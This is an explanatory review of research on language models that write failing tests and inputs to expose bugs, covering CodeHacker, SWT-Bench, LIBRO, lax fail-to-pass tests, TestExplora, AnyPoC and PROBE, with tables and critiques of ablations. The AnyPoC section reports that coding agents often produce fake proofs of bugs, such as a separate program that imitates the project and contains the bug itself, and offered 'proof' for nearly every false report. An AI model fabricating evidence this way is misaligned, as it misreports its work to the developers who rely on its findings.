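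The original CodeContests has many more invalid inputs. Zhou and colleagues found that its tests rejected 46.3% of correct programs but accepted only 7.7% of wrong ones. They say invalid inputs often cause such wrongful rejections.

Repairing the checker improved both figures. In *CodeContests-O* (2026), using a checker instead of exact output comparison made the tests accept more correct programs but reject slightly fewer wrong ones. Like invalid inputs, exact comparison had probably caught some wrong programs for the wrong reason, in this case because they printed a valid answer that differed from the expected one.

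The jump in the last row occurs partly because the added inputs came from attacks on wrong programs in the same collection. These inputs caught about three-quarters of the wrong programs that the earlier tests had missed, a larger share than any single model broke in the main experiment. One likely reason is that, as the researchers observed, an input aimed at one program often breaks others with the same mistake.

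### How the attack works

The attack starts with an analyst, a model that reads the problem and the buggy program. It alternates between reasoning and tool use, much like REFUTE's agents. It can run the buggy program on inputs it chooses and run Python code for calculations, such as counting the steps a slow program would need. Finally, it writes a report on the suspected fault.

Its prompt includes one short sample session about a program that uses 32-bit integers to add up the squares of the numbers from 1 to N, where N can be as large as 1,000,000. The analyst calculates the sum for the largest N in Python and finds that it is far too large for a 32-bit integer. It then runs the program on N = 3, gets the correct answer of 14, and reports that the program will overflow on large inputs. The sum first overflows at N = 1,861, so nearly every permitted input is a failing test case. However,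 the analyst also writes in the report that N = 1,000,000 "fits", which contradicts its own calculation.

Next, a model writes a C++ program that prints an input meant to trigger the suspected fault. One buggy program had to write N as a sum of four different positive integers, at least three of them products of two different primes. It always used 6, 10 and 14, with N − 30 as the fourth number. This repeats a number when N is 36, 40 or 44. The agent found all three values, which a random search among large values of N would have missed.

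If the input doesn't work, the model gets the result and tries again, for up to five turns. If all five fail, the agent uses stress tests, which are random inputs from another model-written program, mostly close to the largest permitted size. The prompt for the stress tests contains the problem statement but not the buggy code, so the tests aren't aimed at a particular bug. They can still find subtle faults. One buggy program chose its answer using patterns that hold for small numbers, and a stress test with N = 998,787 made it fail.

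A third generator is for programs that use hashing, which represents long data by short numbers. It looks for different pieces of data that such a program would treat as the same.

### Switching the reasoning off

The researchers ran the agent with five models and repeated the experiment on three of them with reasoning switched off. "Turns" is the average number of turns the model took when one of its own inputs succeeded.

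| Model | Success, reasoning on | Turns | Success, reasoning off | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.83% | 1.24 | 23.76% | 2.45 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 51.40% | 1.35 | not reported | |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 38.37% | 1.58 | 20.06% | 2.68 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview | 35.65% | 1.62 | not reported | |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.64% | 1.89 | 10.00% | 2.91 |

Without reasoning, the three models lost between 48% and 63% of their successes, even though they could still run code and retry after a failure. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning did no better than the much weaker Qwen3-32B with reasoning.

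Reasoning also seems to matter more for breaking programs than for writing them. Without reasoning, the share of problems DeepSeek V3.2 solved on the stricter tests this work produced fell by about a quarter, from 81.6% to 59.7%, while its success at breaking programs fell by almost two-thirds.

*CodeHacker* concludes that hacking is a reasoning task. The result supports this, but the experiment doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning at all. The prompt for the targeted inputs includes an instruction to think step by step, so a model in its non-reasoning mode may still write out some steps. The experiment therefore measures the value of a trained reasoning mode, including the extra text the model produces in it.

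The effect may not hold for every model or task. *LiveFMBench* (2026) tested a related skill, writing formal specifications of what a program should do, and reasoning helped every model it compared, including DeepSeek V3.2. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not benefit from reasoning on the tool-use tasks in *CCTU* (2026). In one case, Claude found the answer without reasoning by adjusting its search settings after a failed query, but with reasoning it changed several settings at once and never found the answer. An agent that probes a buggy program could make the same mistake.

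### Removing one part at a time

The researchers carried out the removals with GPT-5-Mini, its reasoning still on.

| Version of the agent | Success | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 51.40% | |
| Without refinement | 46.60% | 4.80 |
| Without the analyst | 49.86% | 1.54 |
| Without stress tests | 50.12% | 1.28 |
| Without the hashing generator | 51.00% | 0.40 |

The paper says the analyst "plays a vital role" and the stress tests give a "minor but necessary boost". The table doesn't support this distinction. The drops from removing each differ by only about a quarter of a point, and the agent kept 97% of its successes without the analyst.

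The drops for the analyst and the stress tests could be due to chance. If each version ran on all of the about 6,000 targets, the difference between two scores has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, and fewer targets would make it wider. Only the drop for refinement is clearly larger than that. A list of which programs each version broke would allow a more sensitive test, as with the REFUTE prompts.

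The hashing generator is easier to assess, even though removing it caused the smallest drop. The agent used this specialised tool on only about 0.4% of the programs, and it broke all of them. Without it, the result fell by 0.4 points, so the other parts evidently couldn't break those programs.

Refinement has the largest effect, but the table probably understates how often the agent relied on it. GPT-5-Mini's successful inputs took 1.35 turns on average. If the first attempt counts as one turn and later successes typically needed one or two more, roughly 18% to 35% of its successes came after a failed attempt. Losing all of these would have caused a drop of roughly 9 to 18 points, rather than the 4.8 observed. The stress tests run whenever the model's own inputs fail, so without refinement they may have found failing inputs for many of these programs.

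*Test vs Mutant* (2026), which describes a system that writes tests for Java code, also found that repeated attempts contributed more than any other part of the system. They produced better tests than a single round even when the model was told only that its tests had missed some planted faults, and not which ones. Some of the benefit of refinement may therefore come simply from trying again.

The four drops add up to 8 points, far less than the 41 that DeepSeek V3.2 lost without reasoning. The comparison is rough because the models differ. GPT-5-Mini may need an analyst less because it already reasons at length before it writes an input. The analyst might help DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning much more, since it would make the model examine the program step by step. The paper doesn't report results for removing parts from an agent that uses that model.

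### Parts that can replace each other

Without the analyst, the agent still looks for the bug, because the prompt for the targeted inputs also contains the problem, the buggy code and an instruction to find the bug. Analysing the bug is the first step listed in that prompt. The agent loses the analyst's separate report and the chance to run the program while writing it. The printed prompt has no marked place for that report, though it ends with a request for a generator "based on this advice".

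On the largest-sum program, the analyst might run "-3 -1", get 0 and report that `best` starts at the wrong value. Without the analyst, the model that writes the input could identify the same line and choose the same list. The analyst's report would also be enough if that model only followed instructions and didn't look for the bug itself. Without the analyst or the model's own search for the bug, the agent would depend on stress tests, whose random lists of 100 numbers would almost never be all negative.

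| Analyst's report | Input writer looks for the bug | Program broken |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes |
| no | no | almost never |

Removing either part alone changes nothing, so an ablation would make both look useless even though the agent needs one of them. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) makes the same point about the inner parts of a language model. If two parts do the same essential job, removing them one at a time gives each a value of zero.

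The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the credit differently. For n parts, it takes every order in which one could add them to an empty agent and averages the gain from each part:

value of part i = (1/n!) × Σ (score with i and the parts before it − score with only the parts before it), summed over all n! orders.

In the example, whichever part is added first gets credit for the whole success and the other gets none, so each gets half the credit when the two orders are averaged. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) uses this method to assess the modules of language-model agents. The drawback is that the method needs a score for every combination of parts, and CodeHacker's ablation covers only five of the 16 combinations of its four removable parts.

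Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a later system, *Solvita*, which combines a module that builds general tests with a "hacker" much like CodeHacker's, with an analyst and three ways to generate inputs. They measured the share of wrong programs detected by each module alone and by both together, which shows how much the two can overlap on real programs.

| Model | General tests only | Hacker only | Both |
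|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.8% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.9% | 82.7% | 88.1% |

With Claude Opus 4.6, removing the general tests from the full system lowers the detection rate by only 5.2 points, to 87.6%, although those tests detect 82.4% of the wrong programs on their own. These two rates add up to 170%, so the two modules must overlap on at least 70% of the programs. Because of this overlap, the ablation alone would have made the general tests look unimportant.

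Performance dropped slightly when Zhou and colleagues removed AutoCode's three input strategies one at a time. The full system accepted 1.3% of wrong programs, and removing a strategy raised this to between 1.4% and 1.7%, each figure with a margin of 0.2 points. The strategies may catch many of the same errors, but it is also hard to measure how much each part contributes when the full system makes so few errors. They didn't report results with all three strategies removed at once.

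An agent's parts can also interfere with each other. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common agent parts on tasks that don't involve finding bugs. On school mathematics problems, the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 43% with tools, step-by-step reasoning and self-review, but only 24% when planning and memory were added. It scored 22% with tools alone, so comparing only that score with the score for all five parts would hide the benefit of reasoning and self-review.

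The value of a part also depends on the model. On HotpotQA, adding self-review to an agent with tools lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B but raised that of Llama-3.1-70B, although the 70B result comes from a single run. Removing parts from CodeHacker might therefore have different effects with DeepSeek V3.2. Interactions between parts are not always important, though. For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, Liu explained about 92% of the variation among the 32 combinations by giving each part a fixed effect.

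The most useful extra experiment on CodeHacker would be to remove all four parts at once, leaving little more than a zero-shot prompt asking for an input generator. The gap between that version's score and the full agent's 51.40% would show how much the parts contribute together, which the four separate drops can't show.

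## Failing tests for bugs in real software projects

Real software projects rarely have the exact input rules and reference solutions that contest problems come with. If the largest-sum program were a function in a real project, its documentation might not cover empty lists, and the closest thing to a reference solution would be the maintainers' later fix.

The test is also harder to run. On Codeforces, a failing test case is just text that the program reads. In a project, it is code that has to go in the right file, import the right parts of the project and work with the project's testing software. If any of this goes wrong, the test ends in an error, just as it would if it had found a bug. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes tests that don't compile and environment failures from failures that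 expose the reported bug.

Researchers have tested models on reproducing bugs that someone has described and on finding bugs that no one has reported. Models succeed far more often when they have a description.

### The fail-to-pass criterion

A fail-to-pass test fails on the project as it was before the repair and passes on the repaired version. Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *SWT-Bench*, write R for the original project, X for the repair and R ∘ X for the repaired project. A test s is fail-to-pass if

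exec(s, R) = F and exec(s, R ∘ X) = P,

where exec is F if running the test raises any error and P if it doesn't.

Suppose a project has a function `largest_sum` that starts `best` at 0. A user reports that it returns 0 for the list [-3, -1], and also asks for an option called `allow_empty`. The maintainers correct the starting value and add the option in the same change. Here are some tests a model might write:

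| What the test requires | Original version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| `largest_sum([-3, -1]) == -1` | fails | passes |
| `largest_sum([-3, -1]) == -3` | fails | fails |
| `largest_sum([2, -1, 3]) == 4` | passes | passes |
| `largest_sum([-3, -1]) == 0` | passes | fails |
| `largest_sum([2, -1, 3], allow_empty=False) == 4` | fails | passes |

The first test reproduces the bug. The last test also meets the criterion, but for the wrong reason. It calls the function with the `allow_empty` option, which the repaired function accepts but the original lacks, so the original raises an error. The test doesn't include a list of negative numbers.

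A flaky test, which sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the code, can also meet the criterion by chance. Mündler and colleagues dropped 311 of their 2,294 bugs because they couldn't check the repair reliably, and flaky tests were one of the main causes.

### LIBRO, an early few-shot method

*Large Language Models are Few-shot Testers* (Kang, Yoon and Yoo, 2022) introduced LIBRO, which turns a bug report into a Java test. The prompt contains the report's title and text, the instruction "Provide a self-contained example that reproduces this issue", and the opening words of a Java test, `public void test`. OpenAI's Codex then continues the text. One report described how some `equals` methods in a mathematics library return true when both arguments are NaN ("not a number"). Codex wrote a test that calls the method with two NaNs and checks that the result is false.

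In the few-shot versions, the prompt first shows one or two other bug reports with the tests that reproduce them. Kang and colleagues compared several versions on 750 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects:

| Examples in the prompt | Tests written per bug | Bugs reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 124 |
| One | 10 | 166 |
| One from the same project | 10 | 152 |
| Two | 10 | 173 |
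| Two | 50 | 251 |

The first example raised the success rate by 5.6 points, more than the margin of error of about 4 points. The second made no clear difference. Examples from the same project seemed to help less because Codex sometimes copied them when it shouldn't have. But on REFUTE, three examples had no detectable effect on newer models. The examples may have mainly shown Codex what a reproducing test looks like, which newer models may have already learned.

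LIBRO fits each new test into the project by adding it to the existing test file that shares the most words with it. It then searches the project for any missing imports. When Kang and colleagues put developers' own tests from two projects through this process, 89% ran normally.

A developer needs the test before the repair exists, so LIBRO can check only that a test fails on the buggy version, which is weak evidence that it reproduces the bug. At least one test failed for 570 of the 750 bugs, but LIBRO reproduced only 251 of them. LIBRO therefore groups the failing tests by error message and shows the developer results only if at least two of the 50 tests fail with the same message. This rule kept 350 bugs, and LIBRO had a correct test for 219 of them (63%). Its first suggestion was correct for 149. When Kang and colleagues required more than ten tests to fail with the same message, the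 proportion of kept bugs with a correct test rose to 84%, but LIBRO kept only 42% of the bugs it had reproduced.

Codex's training data may have included the Defects4J bugs. LIBRO reproduced 10 of 31 bugs from after that data ended, nearly the same rate as on Defects4J.

### SWT-Bench: prompts and agents on the same bugs

SWT-Bench reuses the bugs of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair reported issues in 12 popular Python projects, which average over 1,500 files and 300,000 lines of code. Mündler and colleagues kept 1,983 issues and ran their main comparison on 276 of them. A model succeeds only if it writes at least one fail-to-pass test and none of its tests fail on the repaired version, so it can't succeed by writing many contradictory tests.

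All the methods in this table used a GPT-4 model from November 2023. "Usable" means that software could apply the model's changes to the project.

| Method | Usable | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, standard edit format | 48.6% | 3.6% |
| Zero-shot, simpler edit format | 89.5% | 9.4% |
| Simpler format, best of five tests chosen with the repair | 93.1% | 20.3% |
| LIBRO, choosing from five tests without the repair | 92.0% | 14.1% |
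| SWE-agent | 87.3% | 15.9% |
| SWE-agent, told to run its tests | 85.5% | 18.5% |

Both zero-shot prompts contain the issue, some files found by keyword search, and an instruction to write tests as an edit to the project. The first prompt requires the standard edit format, which needs exact line numbers and copies of the surrounding code. The second uses a simpler format that lets the model give a whole function and say where it goes. This change alone raised the number of successes from 10 to 26, so many of the first prompt's failures came from the format rather than from misunderstanding the bugs.

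SWE-agent is a tool-using agent for repairing code. To adapt such agents, the researchers often did little more than replace a phrase like "solve the issue" with a request for tests. SWE-agent reproduced 44 issues, and 51 when it was told to run its tests before submitting them. The difference could be due to chance, unless the second run also reproduced at least 43 of the 44 issues reproduced in the first.

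Mündler and colleagues varied the contents of the zero-shot prompt on 172 of the issues. Showing the test file that the developers had changed raised the success rate from 8.1% to 15.1%. Showing a repair and the files it changed gave a rate of 10.5%, whether or not the repair was correct. Similarly, showing the reference solution in the prompt made no detectable difference on REFUTE.

SWE-agent's success at reproducing an issue was also largely unrelated to its success at repairing it. It reproduced 44 of the 276 issues and repaired 50, but did both for only 7, close to the 8 or so expected if the two were unrelated (44 × 50 / 276). The tests were still useful for checking repairs. Keeping only the repairs that passed all of SWE-agent's own tests more than doubled the share that were correct, to 47.8%, but discarded about 80% of the correct repairs.

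Scores have since risen considerably. On the SWT-Bench leaderboard in early 2026, IBM's e-Otter++, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 52.5% on the 276 issues. Mistral AI's DevstralTestGen reached 89.1%, but it appears to belong to a separate group of systems that write stand-alone scripts, which don't have to fit into the project. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) reports that tests from the company LogicStar were fail-to-pass for 87.1% of the issues in SWT-Bench Verified, a set of 433 human-checked issues.

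Even these scores come from models that are no longer the newest. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 repairs 97% of the issues in the set that SWT-Bench Verified comes from. Test-writing scores for such models would probably be higher too, but harder to interpret, because the issues and their repairs have been public for years.

### When a fail-to-pass test is too weak

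A test can expose the right bug and still accept a wrong repair. Suppose a test requires only that `largest_sum([-3, -1])` is not 0, and someone changes the function to return the first number in the list whenever `best` ends at 0. The test now passes, even though the function returns −3 instead of −1. A test that required −1 would have caught the mistake.

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, from July 2026, describes a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy left out the brackets around certain denominators when it printed a formula, which changed the formula's meaning. The paper classifies three tests for this bug as rigorous, lax and misaligned. The rigorous test required the exact correct text for two formulas, and it accepted the developers' repair and rejected a plausible but wrong one. The lax test required only that the text differ from the known wrong text, so it accepted both repairs.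 The misaligned test required a simplified version of the formula, which the wrong repair happened to produce, so it accepted the wrong repair and rejected the right one. The rigorous and lax tests are both fail-to-pass.

To measure laxity, the researchers had GPT-5-mini alter the developers' repair in 280 ways for each bug. The altered repairs were meant to look plausible but leave the bug in place, for instance by suppressing a warning or handling only the input in the test. The researchers ran each one against the model's test and the developers' test and computed

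laxity rate = (altered repairs that pass the model's test but fail the developers' test) / (all altered repairs).

They then gave tests from four existing systems to an agent running on GPT-5-mini and asked it to repair the bugs. They counted a fail-to-pass test as lax if its laxity rate was at least 20.2%, the median.

| Test given to the agent | Number of tests | Repaired without the test | Repaired with the test |
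|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% |

When the tests are divided at the median, all the benefit came from the rigorous ones. A median split always produces equal groups, so we can't infer from their sizes how common lax tests are. With the line at 5% instead, the lax tests raised the repair rate by 2.5 points, still far less than the 8.6 points for the rest.

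The way a system writes its tests may affect how lax they are. Liang and colleagues explain that AssertFlip first has a model write a test that passes on the buggy code, then inverts what the test requires. On our example, the model would write that the result must be 0, and the inverted test would require only that it is not 0, which is the lax test above. In the repair experiment, 61% of AssertFlip's fail-to-pass tests were lax, compared with 43% to 52% for the other three systems.

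The paper's own system, CoHarden, tries to produce stricter tests as it repairs a bug:

1. The agent writes a test from the bug report and may not change the project's code yet.
2. It writes a repair and revises the test, so that the test fails without the repair and passes with it.
3. A model makes up to 12 faulty variants of the repair.
4. Software runs the variants against the new test and the previous one. If the new test accepts more than 20% of them that the previous test rejected, CoHarden goes back to the first test, keeps the repair and tells the agent which variants got through.
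5. CoHarden stops when the agent has made a real change to the test without loosening it, or after five rounds.

With GPT-5-mini, CoHarden repaired 69.4% of the 433 issues, compared with 61.4% for the same agent writing a test and a repair without these steps. During the rounds, the share of correct repairs rose even though the share of fail-to-pass tests fell from 83.3% to 78.9%, so the tests would have appeared to get worse if judged by fail-to-pass alone.

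Writing the test before the repair seems to matter because an agent that writes both together tends to base them on the same misreading of the bug report. Without CoHarden, the test and the repair were both wrong for 19.9% of the issues, compared with the 10.6% expected if the errors were independent.

The developers' tests, which serve as the standard here, can be too weak to catch wrong repairs. *UTBoost* (2025) used a model to write extra tests for SWE-bench and found 345 wrong repairs that the original tests had accepted.

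### Finding a bug that nobody has reported

*TestExplora* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026), a benchmark from Microsoft, omits the bug report. It uses 1,552 past repairs from 482 projects, with the code restored to its state before each repair. The prompt asks for tests of certain functions and describes what these functions should do, what they take and return, and which errors they may raise. It doesn't hint at a defect, so the model has to notice that the code doesn't match its documentation.

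However, the prompt narrows the search by naming the functions that the developers' own test for the repair calls directly. The faulty code is typically only one call away from these functions. A developer looking for unknown bugs would not know which functions to name.

The documentation is a less reliable guide to correct behavior than a contest problem's statement. Few of the functions had adequate descriptions, so Liu and colleagues had another agent, DocAgent, write them. A description written from buggy code can describe the bug as intended behavior, as some descriptions did in the experiment by Zhao, Zhou and Cohen.

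The table shows how often models without tools wrote at least one fail-to-pass test for a repair. The last column gives the share of all their tests that passed on the repaired version.

| Model | Success, code hidden | Success, code shown | Tests that pass after the repair, code shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.2% | 7.5% | 84.8% |
| o4-mini | 2.6% | 5.9% | 72.3% |
| o3-mini | 3.9% | 4.2% | 76.5% |
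| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1% | 2.6% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 1.8% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2.1% | 1.4% | 68.8% |

These scores are low even though the rule is more lenient than SWT-Bench's. A model still succeeds if some of its other tests wrongly fail on the repaired version, and many tests did. Based on GPT-5-mini's figures, about 15% of its tests failed this way, so a developer would probably have seen many more false alarms than real bugs.

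Seeing the code helped five of the six models, whereas Konstantinou and colleagues found that adding faulty code to a task description made tests worse. The results may differ because a model needs to see a project's code to call it properly. All six models wrote a larger share of tests that passed on the repaired version when they could see the code. Qwen3-Coder wrote the most tests, about 19 on average, but had the lowest success rate with the code shown.

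Liu and colleagues report a best result of 16.06% for state-of-the-art models. SWE-agent with GPT-5-mini scored 17.27%, or 29.7% when any of five tries could succeed. GPT-5-mini without the agent scored 7.5% on the full benchmark and 11.8% on a smaller version of it, so exploring the project and running code evidently helped. Liu and colleagues ran agents only with the code visible, so the agent results should be compared with the white-box figures.

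GPT-5-mini's results also give a rough idea of how much a bug report helps. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* reports that GPT-5-mini, run as an agent that wrote only tests, produced a fail-to-pass test for about 60% of the SWT-Bench Verified issues. The agents and projects differ, and the SWT-Bench issues are older and better known, but the gap between 60% and 17% is too wide for those differences to explain entirely. On VIBEPASS, a bare warning that the program was wrong added only about 11 points, but a bug report also describes what goes wrong and often when.

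### Tests that confirm suspected bugs

Models can also list suspected bugs in a project without testing them, but many are not real bugs, so someone has to check each one. In *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents do most of the checking by writing a proof of concept, which is a script, command or input that triggers the suspected bug.

One agent reads the code and rejects reports that misunderstand it. A second writes the proof of concept, runs it and saves the results. A third runs it again in a fresh copy of the project, without seeing the second agent's reasoning, and decides whether the bug occurred under realistic conditions. The third agent is there because coding agents often produce something that only looks like proof, such as a separate program that imitates the project and has the bug in its own code.

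Zhao and colleagues tested this on 192 reports, half of them true. For the half that models had written, they drew the false reports from those AnyPoC had already rejected, which favours AnyPoC. The other 96 came from people who had reported bugs to the projects, and give a fairer comparison:

| Agent | True reports with a valid proof (of 48) | True reports rejected (of 48) | False reports rejected (of 48) |
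|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 24 | 19 | 40 |
| Codex | 24 | 7 | 8 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 26 | 21 | 47 |

Claude Code ran on Opus 4.5, and Codex ran on GPT-5.2-Codex. Codex here is OpenAI's coding agent, not the older model behind LIBRO. On their own, both agents offered a "proof" for nearly every false report. AnyPoC rejected most of the false reports, but also about 40% of the true ones.

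A simple bug-finding agent produced about 2,700 reports on 12 large projects, including Firefox, Chromium and SQLite. Using AnyPoC, three of the researchers narrowed these to 121 new bugs. The projects' developers confirmed 108 of them and fixed 92, and had not yet decided on the other 13. The 121 exclude two more reports that the developers judged to describe intended behaviour. The developers also adopted 46 of the proofs as permanent tests.

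For one of the Firefox bugs, the agent's test compared running times instead of outputs, because the bug made the code slow but didn't change its answer. Firefox speeds up JavaScript by translating it into machine code, but when a script took the negative of the text "2147483648", Firefox always abandoned the machine code and fell back to a slower version. The test ran the same loop with "2147483648" and with "42", and measured 165 milliseconds for the first and 5 for the second.

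Confirmation by developers is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because the bugs were new and the developers knew the software. Developers accepted 98% of the 110 reports they had decided on. But the rate is high partly because the researchers checked the reports and chose which ones to send. It doesn't measure how many real bugs were among the roughly 2,600 reports they discarded, or how many the bug-finding agent missed. The agent looks for code that resembles the project's past bugs, so it is likely to miss new kinds of mistake.

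Company figures have the same gap. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 campaign to find security flaws. Six security firms checked 1,900 potential findings, and developers had fixed 97 flaws by May. Zhao and colleagues present this as evidence that AnyPoC saves labour, though security flaws may take more work to check than ordinary bugs.

### How many bugs the agents miss

Estimating what such counts leave out requires a list of bugs that the agents could have found. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) built one by taking 20 projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collecting 2,457 bugs that were already present and that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The list is imperfect, since the researchers rejected 12 of the 100 bugs they checked by hand.

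Ten recent models then searched the old versions and described the bugs they found, without having to write tests. An agent that examined a whole project in one session found less than 1% of the listed bugs, which the maintainers later fixed. Dividing all the files into small groups and searching each group in its own session raised this about tenfold. The best result, from GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, was 20.8%.

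At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a bug on the list, but most of the others were apparently real. A panel of models, which had to try to demonstrate each bug by running code, accepted 84% of the unlisted findings. The researchers graded 180 findings themselves and agreed with the panel on 93% of those where both reached a verdict. A project could therefore confirm many of an agent's reports even though the agent had missed most of the bugs its maintainers would later fix.

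The agents also tended to find different kinds of bug from those the maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic and comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing case for a kind of input that the software supports, made up 8% of the agents' findings and 18% of the maintainers' fixes. Within the same type of bug, repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes, so running the same agent again is an inefficient way to find the bugs it missed.
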